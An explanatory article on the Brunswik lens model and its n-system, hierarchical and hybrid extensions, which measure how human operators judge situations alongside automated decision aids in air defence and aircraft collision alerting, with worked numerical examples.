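# Human judgment with automated decision aids and the hybrid lens model

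## What is a lens model, and how does it measure a person's judgment?

The lens model is a statistical method for describing how a person makes judgments from uncertain information and how accurate those judgments are. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it to study perception, and from the 1950s Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical and other expert judgment. In air defence, aviation and process control, people often judge a situation from sensor readings with the help of an automated decision aid, a computer that takes in the same kind of information and gives an estimate or recommendation but leaves the judgment to the operator. In the early 2000s two industrial engineers, Younho Seong and Ann Bisantz, extended the lens model to an operator who sees both the raw information and an aid's estimate, and named the result the hybrid lens model.

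### An operator and an aid

Suppose an operator has to decide whether each aircraft on a display is hostile, using sensor readings of its speed, heading and altitude. No single reading is enough, because an airliner off its usual route can look much like an attacker for a while. An automated aid combines the same readings into one number, the probability of an attack. Seong and Bisantz described this arrangement in a 2002 newsletter of the Brunswik Society, and their later experiment, *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), also used an aircraft identification task. The operator sees both the readings and the aid's estimate, and when they suggest different answers, has to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

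Engineers call work like this supervisory control, meaning that a person oversees a process through a computer instead of handling it directly. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives reports, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and effectors. The broad sense also covers a computer that transforms a mass of data into an integrated display. In either case, the computer may mainly carry out commands, mainly interpret incoming data and advise, or do both.

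In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four classes of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing an action. An aid that displays a probability of attack analyses information. A system that fired on the aircraft would implement an action, and its mistakes would take effect unless somebody stepped in. The aid's mistakes take effect only through the operator's decisions, so how well the operator and aid perform together depends on the operator's judgment.

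Reliance is the operator's behaviour towards the aid's output, whether they adopt the estimate, move partway towards it, or ignore it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings and reliance by observing what people do. An operator may trust an automated system but not rely on it because they have no time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Sheridan and Hennessy mention a study in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm even though available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

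People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use the established terms misuse for the first kind of failure and disuse for the second, and they call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. To learn whether an operator's judgments were right, or what made them wrong, someone has to compare them with the true state of the world over many cases, because trust ratings and counts of accepted recommendations don't show either.

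### Judging an unseen state from fallible cues

Brunswik, who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, began with perception. A person looking at a distant object must infer its size from the retinal image, some colour and a degree of haze. Brunswik thought that most dealings with the world have this form, in which people infer a remote state of affairs, the criterion, from nearby cues that are only probabilistically related to it. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, trace the picture of a lens to his colleague Fritz Heider. In the usual drawing, lines spread from the criterion to the cues and converge again on the judgment, as rays do through a lens. Brunswik added the experiments and numbers, in which Heider had little interest.

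In the drawing, the line between a cue and the criterion represents the cue's ecological validity, which is how strongly the two are related. (Many social scientists now use the phrase to mean the realism of an experiment, but Brunswik did not.) The line between the cue and the person's judgments represents cue utilization, which is how strongly those two are related. A good judge relies on the cues with high validity. Since cues tend to be correlated, a judge can often use one in place of another that is missing or unclear. Brunswik called this ability vicarious functioning.

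Ecological validities depend on the set of cases. An aircraft flying straight towards a ship might be a strong sign of hostility in an empty stretch of ocean but a weak one beneath a busy air route. Brunswik therefore asked researchers to sample cases from the setting to which they wanted to generalise, a practice called representative design. Hammond and his colleagues followed it in a 1987 study of 21 highway engineers, who judged the safety of 40 real highways from ten cues. The criterion was each road's accident rate over seven years, and most of the cue values came from highway department records. Kaufmann and colleagues complain that few researchers have taken such care to make their cases representative.

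Hammond was the first to apply the lens model outside perception. His 1955 paper used data from his student Todd, who had asked ten clinicians to judge the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, write that Hammond's approach was new because he wanted to explain how clinicians reach whatever accuracy they have, while others had only measured it. He proposed treating the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model".

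The median clinician's judgments correlated 0.47 with the IQ scores. The best weighted sum of the four most valid Rorschach cues correlated 0.479, so the median clinician did about as well as a linear formula could with those cues. Hammond found that some clinicians used worthless cues and others neglected good ones. When the clinicians could also read the verbal record of the test, the median correlation rose to 0.64. It could exceed 0.479 because the verbal record held information that the four cues left out.

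Hammond also fitted a weighted sum of the cues to each clinician's own judgments. He found the weights using 39 of the patients and tested them on the other 39, where the median correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.85. A simple formula could approximate how a clinician used the cues, though a good fit does not prove that the clinician adds up weighted cues in their head. Asking people for their weights is a poor substitute for fitting them. Todd's clinicians could not state theirs accurately, although later researchers found that people are fairly good at recognising their own weights among several sets.

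Researchers have since applied the method in medicine, weather forecasting, accounting and education. More recently, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) used linear models of this kind to compare how organisations and large language models weight the same cues.

### Two regressions on the same cues

Some studies model only the person making the judgments. Dhami and Ayton gave 81 British judges 41 hypothetical bail cases. Such a study can show which cues drove the decisions, but not which decisions were correct, because the defendants were invented. The double-system lens model also requires the true answers. Its two systems are the environment and the person, and the analyst describes both in the same way.

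Suppose an operator rates how likely each of a hundred aircraft is to be hostile, and an analyst later learns which ones were. For each aircraft, the analyst then has the cue values X1 to Xk, the criterion Ye (say, 1 for hostile and 0 for not) and the operator's judgment Ys. The subscript e stands for environment and s for subject, the person judging.

The first step is a linear regression of the criterion on the cues. The analyst looks for the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the truth, in the sense of the smallest total squared error:

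Ye = b0 + b1·X1 + … + bk·Xk + Ue

The weighted sum, written Ŷe, is the model's prediction of the criterion. The residual, Ue, is the criterion minus this prediction.

The second step repeats the procedure with the operator's judgments in place of the criterion. The cues stay the same, and so do the cases:

Ys = a0 + a1·X1 + … + ak·Xk + Us

*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* presents the standard regression version of the lens model as the same pair of equations, apart from the constants. If the cues are on a common scale, the analyst can compare the two sets of weights. For example, heading might carry twice the weight of speed in the environment, while the operator gives more weight to speed than to heading.

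Five correlations summarise the comparison:

- Achievement (ra) is the correlation between the judgments Ys and the criterion Ye.
- Environmental predictability (Re) is the correlation between the criterion Ye and its prediction Ŷe.
- Consistency (Rs), also known as cognitive control, is the correlation between the judgments Ys and their own prediction Ŷs.
- Linear knowledge (G) is the correlation between the two predictions, Ŷe and Ŷs.
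- Unmodelled agreement (C) is the correlation between the two residuals, Ue and Us.

*A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis* (Yoon, He and Bolton, 2016) gives the double-system model and its equation correctly but contains two slips. In one place it describes Rs as the correlation between the judgments and the predicted criterion, when it should be the correlation between the judgments and the predicted judgments. It also gives the range of achievement as 0 to 1, but achievement is a correlation and can fall to −1. For example, an operator who read the most important cue backwards would score below zero.

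### The lens model equation

Hammond, Hursch and Hursch published an equation that relates the five numbers in 1964, and Tucker simplified it the same year.

Put Ye and Ys on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This leaves every correlation unchanged, and it makes achievement equal to the covariance of the two variables, which is the average of their product. Then write each variable as its prediction plus its residual and multiply out:

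ra = cov(Ŷe, Ŷs) + cov(Ŷe, Us) + cov(Ue, Ŷs) + cov(Ue, Us)

The two middle terms are zero because the residuals from a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every cue in it, and therefore with any weighted sum of those cues. Both predictions are weighted sums of the same cues, so Ŷs is uncorrelated with Ue, and Ŷe is uncorrelated with Us.

The two outer terms remain. Any covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The correlation between the predictions is G by definition, and that between the residuals is C, so only the standard deviations are missing. On the chosen scale Ye has a variance of 1. The regression accounts for a share Re² of this and leaves 1 − Re² in the residual. The prediction Ŷe therefore has standard deviation Re, and the residual Ue has √(1 − Re²). The same reasoning gives Rs and √(1 − Rs²) on the judge's side. Put together:

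ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

These steps do not assume that the world or the operator is really linear. The equation is an identity that holds for any set of cases, as long as both regressions use the same cues. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, treated the equation as one application of a general method for splitting a correlation into components, and extended it to judges who work from different cues, in which case the middle terms need not be zero.

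The first product is the accuracy that the two linear models account for. Re depends only on the task, so it is low for everyone if sensors are noisy or if hostile and friendly aircraft behave alike. Dhami and Mumpower call Re an upper limit on achievement. This is exactly true when C is zero and nearly true in most tasks, because the second product tends to be negligible. Brehmer found in a series of experiments that people also become less consistent when the task is less predictable, which lowers their achievement further. His explanation was that they keep changing how they use the cues in search of better results, but noisy feedback makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped.

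Rs measures how closely a person's judgments match the linear model fitted to those judgments. An operator who rates the same aircraft 0.4 in the morning and 0.7 in the afternoon will have a lower Rs. An operator who applies a non-linear rule with perfect consistency will also have a lower Rs, because a linear model cannot reproduce that rule. A researcher can distinguish between these two causes by presenting some cases twice and checking whether the ratings agree.

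G is high when the person's cue weights lead to nearly the same predictions as the environment's weights, even if the weights themselves differ. If fast aircraft also tend to fly high, an operator who uses only speed will make nearly the same predictions as one who splits the weight between speed and altitude, and G will be close to 1 for both.

The second product is the accuracy that the linear models miss. C is above zero if the operator picks up something true that a weighted sum of the listed cues cannot express, for instance that a low altitude is suspicious only when speed is high. A useful cue that the analyst forgot to list has the same effect, as the verbal record would have had in Todd's study. The product is small whenever either model fits well, because that model's residuals are then small.

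### A worked example

Suppose an operator has G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.85 and C = 0.1. The first product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.612. The second is 0.1 × √(1 − 0.64) × √(1 − 0.7225), or about 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.527 ≈ 0.032. Achievement is the sum of the two, about 0.64. Average achievement was 0.56 across the 249 task environments in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), so this operator is somewhat better than the typical participant in such a study.

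| Operator | G | Rs | First product | Second product | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| With perfect consistency | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.720 | 0 | 0.72 |
| With perfect linear knowledge | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| With both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.80 |

Perfect consistency would raise achievement by about 0.08, to 0.72, and perfect linear knowledge would raise it by about 0.07. The gain from consistency is a little smaller than it would be from the first product alone, because an operator whose judgments follow the linear model exactly has no residual, so the small contribution from unmodelled agreement disappears. Replacing the operator with the operator's own linear model would also give 0.72. With both improvements, achievement reaches 0.80, the value of Re. To exceed that, the operator would need better sensors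 or additional cues, or would have to find non-linear patterns in the cues already on the display.

Two operators can have the same achievement for different reasons. With Re still at 0.8 and C at zero, an operator with perfect knowledge (G = 1) and a consistency of 0.8 has an achievement of 0.64, and so does an operator with perfect consistency and a G of 0.8. The second operator consistently uses the wrong cue weights and would benefit from learning the right ones, which the first already knows but applies inconsistently.

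Hammond and his colleagues found a similar pattern in 1964, when they reanalysed an experiment by Grebstein. Three groups of clinicians with different levels of training had predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues, and Grebstein had concluded that performance did not improve with experience. The reanalysis put Re at 0.79, which is probably too high because it was estimated from ten cues and only 30 patients. The groups did not differ in Rs or C, but the more sophisticated clinicians had higher G, meaning that they used the cues in closer agreement with the cues' actual validities. Multiplying G by Re and Rs shrinks the difference between groups, which may be why it did not show up when Grebstein compared accuracy alone.

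## How can one model compare a person with an automated system?

The derivation of the lens equation does not require either variable to be the truth, so an analyst can replace the criterion with a second judge's judgments of the same cases. The equation then describes how closely the two judges agree. Psychologists first did this with pairs of people. Hammond, Wilkins and Todd studied conflict between judges in 1966, and Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) write that showing people the weights behind their own judgments has since helped in negotiation and in resolving disagreements. The second judge can also be an alerting algorithm, since the analyst needs only its output for each case.

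### Several judges of the same cases

The n-system lens model has one environment and any number of judges, who all judge the same criterion from the same cues. With two judges it is a triple-system model. The analyst fits one regression to the criterion and one to each judge's judgments, and can then compare any judge with the criterion or with any other judge. For an operator and three algorithms, five regressions are enough to describe four achievements and six pairs of judges. A designer can also study an algorithm that isn't part of a working system by running the proposed rule over recorded cases and comparing its output with people's judgments.

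Call the operator's judgments Ys, as before, and the machine's output for the same aircraft Ym. The middle terms vanish as they did for the criterion, and the correlation between operator and machine is:

rsm = Gsm·Rs·Rm + Csm·√(1 − Rs²)·√(1 − Rm²)

- Agreement (rsm) is the correlation between the operator's judgments and the machine's output.
- Gsm is the correlation between the predictions of their two linear models, and is high when they use the cues in similar ways.
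- Rs and Rm are the correlations of each judge's output with its own linear model.
- Csm is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, and is above zero when operator and machine share something that the linear models miss.

Unlike people, most algorithms give the same output whenever the inputs are the same, so a low Rm usually means that the algorithm combines the cues non-linearly or uses information that the analyst has not listed. For example, an alarm that goes off when distance falls below a threshold is perfectly repeatable, but its Rm will be below 1 because a weighted sum cannot reproduce a sudden step from "no alert" to "alert".

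Csm matters for the same reason. Many alerting rules are conditional, and people can learn conditional rules to some extent. In the Brunswik Society's 2002 newsletter, Pieter Koele described an experiment by his student Mick de Niet in which 46 people learned to predict the severity of an invented disease from two blood measurements. If the second measurement was above average, severity rose with the first; otherwise, it fell as the first rose. A linear model could hardly predict severity (Re = 0.12), but over the last 30 of 90 patients, the participants reached a mean achievement of 0.36, with a G of 0.05 and a C of 0.42. If an algorithm had applied the true rule to these patients, it would have agreed with the participants to the same degree, almost entirely through the second product. An analyst who looked only at Gsm would have concluded that the people and the algorithm had nothing in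 common.

### Agreement and accuracy

The operator in the earlier worked example had a G of 0.9, a consistency of 0.85 and an achievement of 0.64. We can compare this operator with a hypothetical algorithm that matches the environment equally well (G = 0.9) and has an Rm of 0.95, assuming that Gsm is 0.7 and Csm is 0.2.

| Pair | G | First product | C | Second product | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
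| Operator and criterion | 0.90 | 0.612 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| Algorithm and criterion | 0.90 | 0.684 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Operator and algorithm | 0.70 | 0.565 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.60 |

The operator and the algorithm are about equally accurate, but they agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth. This can happen because they can make different errors. For example, the operator might give too much weight to speed and the algorithm too much to altitude. When two judges each have a G of 0.9 with the environment, their G with each other can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.

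Most of the disagreement here arises because the operator and the algorithm weight the cues differently. If the operator became perfectly consistent, agreement would rise only to 0.67, but if the operator adopted the algorithm's relative weights, agreement would rise to 0.84. The operator's achievement would still be 0.64 with the new weights, because they fit the environment no better than the old ones did. Training people to agree with an automated system therefore makes them more accurate only if the system uses the cues better than they do.

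### Detecting a collision course

The main application of the n-system model to automation is *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (Bisantz and Pritchett, 2003). It starts from a common arrangement in which a person makes a judgment in parallel with an automated system, then decides whether to accept the system's output. It uses data from an earlier study of aircraft collision detection.

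*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) reports an experiment that illustrates the task, although it may not be the study that the 2003 paper re-analyses. Participants flew simulated approaches in which two aircraft descended side by side towards closely spaced parallel runways. They watched a traffic display and had to indicate when the other aircraft left its path and came towards them. On some runs the simulator also gave an automatic alert, which they were free to ignore.

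One of two algorithms generated the alerts. The simpler one used a Non-Transgression Zone (NTZ) between the two approach paths. People in earlier experiments had reacted in roughly this way without any algorithm, but the rule does not perform especially well. The other was a prototype from MIT that performed better and was harder to picture. (Carpenter and Kuchar (1997), in *A Probability-Base Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, describe a logic that MIT researchers developed for this task.)

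The experiment had three displays:

- The baseline display imitated the traffic display of TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry, with the other aircraft's heading added.
- The NTZ display added a drawing of the zone.
- The MIT display added the boundary at which the MIT algorithm would alert. Its shape could change every second as new data arrived.

The twelve participants were three flight instructors, six people with some flying experience and three students with none, so the results may not carry over to airline crews. Each participant completed 36 runs, one for each combination of the three displays, three alert conditions (none, NTZ or MIT) and four traffic scenarios. In half the scenarios the NTZ rule raised a false alarm or triggered before the MIT rule, and in the other half the MIT rule triggered first, so the timing of a reaction indicated which rule it resembled.

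Pritchett and Hansman measured the time between a participant's reaction and the moment each algorithm triggered or would have triggered. Without alerts, participants' reactions followed whichever criterion the display showed. The time gap to the NTZ criterion differed significantly between the NTZ display and the baseline (p < 0.01), as did the gap to the MIT criterion between the MIT display and the baseline (p < 0.05). With NTZ alerts, participants reacted closer to the alert if the display showed either criterion. They responded to MIT alerts fastest when the display showed the MIT criterion, and their reactions were furthest from those alerts when it showed the NTZ criterion, but reactions varied so much that neither trend was statistically significant. A later simulator study, *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* (2001), paired alerts with displays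 that either explained them or suggested a different basis for judgment. The pairing could significantly affect both how well participants detected collisions and how much they agreed with the alerts.

### What the lens analysis added

A smaller time gap shows that a display has brought people closer to an algorithm, but not how. People may have begun to weigh position and heading more like the algorithm does, which raises Gsm in the equation for two judges. Or they may have kept their old weights and applied them more consistently, which raises Rs. If Gsm is low, the display might need to show what the algorithm takes into account. If Rs is low, people might need more practice or a display that is easier to read.

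The earlier collision study used analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between conditions. Bisantz and Pritchett re-analyzed the same data with the lens model and found the same main effects. This is reassuring about the method but doesn't independently confirm the effects. The lens model also revealed more about which information participants relied on and how the displays affected their judgments. It showed how those judgments resembled the output of the candidate algorithms and how they differed. Average scores for each condition could not have shown this because they contain no information about cues.

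Bisantz and Pritchett suggest using such comparisons to predict when a person may disagree with an automated system and perhaps not rely on it. The prediction about disagreement is well founded if people keep judging as they did in the sample. Whether they then reject the system's output also depends on other things.

Experience with collision alerts supports part of the idea. In an earlier simulator experiment that Pritchett and Hansman describe, pilots did not conform to a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches, and aircraft lost safe separation more often in those cases. The pilots seemed to apply different criteria from the system's. This matters because TCAS chooses a manoeuvre on the assumption that the pilot will respond within five seconds, pull up or push over at a quarter of a g, and hold the commanded vertical speed (Pritchett and Hansman's longer report, *Pilot Non-Conformance to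 Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, 1997).

Pilots may depart from a command because of information that is not among the model's cues. In a questionnaire study of TCAS II, pilots reported intentionally not following the commanded manoeuvre in 24.7% of cases. Some said they ignored commands when they could see the other aircraft or knew its intentions from the radio. An analyst who knows about such information can add it as a cue, and the algorithm's weight on it should be near zero. If the analyst leaves it out, its effect ends up in the operator's residual and looks like inconsistency.

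Pritchett and Hansman argue that pilots who trust their own reasoning more than the system's are likely to check its commands and act on their own view, while those with more confidence in the system feel less need to check. If pilots have equal confidence in both, their actions are hard to predict. Low agreement in an n-system analysis therefore shows where a pilot who checks is likely to object, but not how often pilots will check.

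### When the operator has seen the advice

The n-system model treats the operator and the algorithm as parallel judges that both use the cues but not each other's judgments. This fits an operator who commits to a judgment before any alert appears, but not one who has seen the alert. In the 1997 experiment, some responses suggested that participants had used alerts as additional input to their reasoning, or as a prompt to evaluate the situation. Others suggested that participants trusted their own reaction more when an alert coincided with it.

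If the operator in the worked example averages the algorithm's output with their own first judgment, with both on the same scale, agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.89. The operator still reads speed, heading and altitude exactly as before. But when the analyst fits the n-system model to the final judgments, Gsm is 0.93 instead of 0.70, as though the operator had learned to read those cues much as the algorithm does. Csm also rises, from 0.20 to 0.63, because the final judgments now include some of the algorithm's non-linear patterns. This increase might make an analyst suspect copying, but the model has no term for how much weight the operator gave to the advice.

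The hierarchical lens model includes a term for the aid's influence on the operator. It arranges judges in levels, and the output of a judge at one level becomes a cue for a judge at the next. For example, specialists assess the evidence, and a manager decides on the basis of their reports. For an operator with an aid, the analyst first regresses the aid's estimate on the raw cues, and then regresses both the operator's judgments and the criterion on the aid's estimate. Multiplying the weights along the path gives the influence of a raw cue on the final judgment. If one extra unit of speed raises the aid's estimate by 0.4, and each unit of the estimate raises the operator's judgment by 0.5, then one extra unit of speed raises the operator's judgment by 0.2 through the aid.

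With a single aid, the upper level of the model becomes very simple. Both predictions are multiples of the same estimate, so G is 1 as long as the operator and the criterion both tend to rise with it. The equation for the operator's achievement reduces to:

ra = rme·rsm + C·√(1 − rme²)·√(1 − rsm²)

Here rme is the aid's achievement, and rsm is again the correlation between operator and aid, which now measures how closely the operator follows the advice. If the second product is small, the operator can be no more accurate than the aid, and is less accurate the more they depart from its advice.

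The hierarchical model leaves out the sensor readings at the operator's level, but an operator in air defence sees them as well as the aid's estimate. Suppose the correlations in the table above came from an operator who had that estimate on the screen. The first product is 0.68 × 0.60, or about 0.41, but the operator's achievement is 0.64. The remaining 0.23 has to come from the second product, which requires a C of 0.40. In the n-system analysis of the same numbers, C between operator and criterion was only 0.10, so most of the supposedly unmodelled skill is the operator's ordinary use of speed, heading and altitude.

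Neither the triple-system design nor the hierarchical design gives the operator both the raw readings and the aid's advice, so Seong and Bisantz combined the two into the hybrid lens model, as they explained in the Brunswik Society's 2002 newsletter.

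## What does the hybrid lens model add?

In the hybrid lens model, the aid is both a judge and a cue. Like the operator, it estimates the criterion from speed, heading and altitude. The display then shows this estimate to the operator as another cue.

### The paths through the model

Seong and Bisantz's note in the Brunswik Society's newsletter has no diagram, but its description of the model is enough to draw one. Imagine the criterion on the left, the raw cues in the middle and the operator's judgment on the right, with the aid's estimate between the cues and the judgment. Four kinds of line connect them:

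- A line from the criterion to each raw cue stands for the cue's ecological validity.
- A line from each raw cue to the aid's estimate stands for the aid's use of that cue.
- A line from each raw cue to the operator's judgment stands for the operator's direct use of that cue.
- A line from the aid's estimate to the operator's judgment stands for the weight that the operator gives to the aid.

Three arcs complete the diagram. The arc from the criterion to the aid's estimate represents the aid's achievement, the arc from the criterion to the operator's judgment represents the operator's achievement with the aid, and the arc from the estimate to the judgment represents the agreement between the two.

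In the hybrid model, speed can affect the operator's judgment by two routes. In the earlier hierarchical example, one extra unit of speed raised the judgment by 0.2 through the aid. Suppose it also raises the judgment by 0.1 directly, because the operator also looks at the speed reading. An analyst who regressed the judgments on the raw cues alone, as in the triple-system design, would find a weight of 0.3 on speed and attribute all of it to the operator's own reading of the display. The hierarchical design leaves out the direct effect of 0.1. The analyst needs a model with both routes to tell how much of the operator's apparent attention to speed comes from the aid.

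### Three judges and their parameters

Seong and Bisantz distinguish three judges: the operator, the aid, and the operator with the aid. To compare them, an analyst needs two sets of judgments from the operator, one made without the aid's estimate and one made with it.

The two researchers write that they redefined the lens parameters for these judges, but their note contains no equations. The definitions here are reconstructed by applying the standard lens model to each judge in turn, and the notation is not the researchers' own. As before, Ye is the criterion, Ys is the operator's unaided judgment, and Ym is the aid's estimate. The new variable, Yh, is the operator's judgment when they can see the aid's estimate.

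| Parameter | Operator alone | Aid alone | Operator with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement: correlation of the output with the criterion | rse | rme | rhe |
| Consistency: correlation of the output with its own linear model | Rs | Rm | Rh |
| Linear knowledge: correlation of that model's predictions with the environment model's | Gs | Gm | Gh |
| Unmodelled agreement: correlation of the residuals with the environment's | Cs | Cm | Ch |

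All the regressions behind this table use only the raw cues. The lens model equation then holds for each judge, with j standing for s, m or h:

rje = Gj·Re·Rj + Cj·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rj²)

Environmental predictability, Re, is the same in all three cases because the judges face the same aircraft and cues. If the operator's unaided judgments were made on a different batch of aircraft, Re could differ between the batches, and a change in achievement might not be due to the aid.

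Comparing rse with rhe shows whether the operator became more accurate, but not how much they relied on the aid. For that, the analyst needs one more regression, with the estimate included among the cues:

Yh = c0 + c1·X1 + … + ck·Xk + w·Ym + Vh

The weights c1 to ck describe the operator's direct use of the raw cues, w is the weight on the aid, and Vh is the residual. The value of w is 0 if the operator ignores the aid and 1 if they copy it, in which case the raw cues get no weight. If the operator averages the aid's estimate with their own first judgment, w is 0.5 and each cue keeps half its original weight. The n-system analysis made such an operator look like someone who had learned to read the cues differently.

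The regression separates w from the cue weights this cleanly only if the operator and the aid share nothing beyond the listed cues. The operator and algorithm in the earlier table shared some non-linear patterns, so the regression would estimate w at 0.67 when its true value was 0.5.

If an aid's estimates are a weighted sum of the operator's own cues plus random error, adding them to the regression of the criterion leaves Re unchanged, and an operator who used the cues perfectly would do best to ignore the aid. Real operators can still gain from it because their weights are imperfect or they apply them inconsistently. An aid based on the same cues can raise Re only if it finds a valid pattern in them that a weighted sum misses, in which case Cm is above zero.

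### Validity, reliability and understandability

*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a related book chapter, presents a framework based on the lens model for describing which aspects of an automated system affect people's trust in it. Three of these aspects are represented separately in the hybrid model, though matching them to parameters is again partly a reconstruction.

An aid's validity is how closely its estimates follow the truth, which is its achievement, rme. Seong and Bisantz label it Re_ADA, where ADA stands for automated decision aid. Re is the symbol for environmental predictability, and it can describe the aid's accuracy because the aid's estimate is a cue for the operator. If that estimate were the only cue, the predictability of the environment would equal the aid's achievement.

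Reliability is how consistently the aid turns cues into estimates, and Rm measures it as long as the aid's rule is linear. Suppose Re is 0.80 and the aid's weights match the environment perfectly (Gm = 1, Cm = 0). If Rm is 0.95, the aid's achievement is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If Rm is 0.60, its achievement is only 0.48. A fault that adds random error to the aid's output could cause such a drop.

An aid can be reliable and still have low validity. If its consistency is 0.95 but its weights fit the environment poorly, with a Gm of 0.63, its achievement is also about 0.48. This aid makes systematic errors, such as putting too much weight on speed and rating every fast airliner as a threat. An operator who knew this could discount its warnings about fast aircraft. The noisy aid's errors follow no pattern, so an operator can't correct them this way, but can reduce them by combining the aid's estimates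 with an independent judgment.

Whether the operator could make such a correction depends on the aid's understandability, meaning how well people can tell how it arrives at an estimate. Seong and Bisantz consider this understanding critical to deciding whether to accept the estimate. Understandability depends on the user as well as the aid, since a system that its designer understands may be opaque to a new watch officer. The similarity between the operator's and the aid's use of cues, Gsm, does not measure understandability, because an operator may know that the aid relies on speed and disagree with it for that reason. A more direct test is to ask operators to predict the aid's estimates from the raw cues and to correlate their predictions with the actual estimates.

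Researchers traditionally used lens model results to improve one person's judgment, often by showing people their own cue weights. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* extends this to systems with several judges, in which one judge receives information about another's policy and performance. The operator can receive this information in advance, which the chapter calls feedforward. The analyst already has to calculate the aid's weights, consistency and achievement, and a display or training course can present these to the operator as meta-information. *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* reports an experiment that varied the quality of the aid and whether such information was present. The information improved performance.

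### The same accuracy with a good aid and a poor one

For example, an operator with partly wrong weights (Gs = 0.75), a consistency of 0.80 and no unmodelled skill achieves 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.48 alone, the same as the noisy aid. The example also assumes that the operator's random errors are unrelated to the aid's. The table shows what happens when the operator ignores an aid, copies it, or averages its estimate with their own judgment on a common scale. The good aid has a consistency of 0.95, and the poor aid has a consistency of 0.60.

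| What the operator does | Gh | Rh | Achievement | Agreement with the aid | Agreement between residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the good aid | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Copies the poor aid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averages with the good aid | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Averages with the poor aid | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The operator has the same achievement when ignoring the good aid, copying the poor aid, or working with no aid. Copying the poor aid nevertheless changes the operator's judgments completely. Linear knowledge rises from 0.75 to 1 because the aid weights the cues correctly, and consistency falls from 0.80 to 0.60 because the aid is erratic. These two changes cancel out, so a supervisor who compared accuracy before and after the aid arrived would conclude that it had made no difference, just as they would if the operator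 had ignored the good aid.

The parameters also suggest a different remedy for each operator. The operator who ignores the good aid needs a reason to use it, since copying it would raise their achievement by 0.28, to 0.76. The operator who copies the poor aid needs a more consistent aid or more confidence in their own judgment, and would reach 0.58 by averaging the aid's estimates with their own. When the aid is good, however, averaging is worse than copying because it mixes accurate estimates with less accurate judgments.

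Overall agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance. The operator who ignores the good aid still agrees with it at 0.57, because both use the same cues with overlapping weights. Agreement between the residuals is a better measure. The analyst removes the part of the aid's estimates and the operator's judgments that the raw cues predict, then correlates what is left. In this example, the aid's residual is random error, which appears nowhere on the display except in the estimate. If the same errors appear in the operator's judgments, they must have come from the aid.

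A practical drawback of this test is that a very consistent aid has hardly any residual. Random error accounts for about 64% of the variance in the poor aid's estimates and about 10% in the good aid's. The better the aid, the harder it is to separate the operator's weight on it from their weights on the cues.

The example also shows why information about a poor aid might be more useful than its estimates. The noisy aid has perfect weights, so an operator who learned them, applied them with their usual consistency of 0.80 and ignored the aid's estimates would achieve 0.64, which is better than copying the aid or averaging with it. Learning and applying the weights of a consistent but wrongly weighted aid would do harm, unless the operator also learned how those weights differed from the environment's.

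### Adding the display to the model

So far, we have treated whatever the operator sees on the screen as the raw cues. But sensors and software have already processed those cues and may have lost or changed some of the information. Brunswik's original drawing partly allowed for this. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that it included "stray causes", unknown variables that affect the cues.

Suppose an aircraft's true speed is the only cue and correlates 0.80 with the criterion, while the displayed speed correlates 0.90 with the true speed. If the display's errors are unrelated to the criterion, the displayed speed correlates 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 with the criterion. Even an operator who follows the display perfectly will achieve no more than 0.72. An analyst who uses the displayed values will put Re at 0.72 and conclude that the environment is hard to predict. An analyst who uses the true values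 will find an Re of 0.80 and an operator consistency of 0.90, and may conclude that the operator is careless. Neither analysis has a term for the display error that lowers achievement from 0.80 to 0.72.

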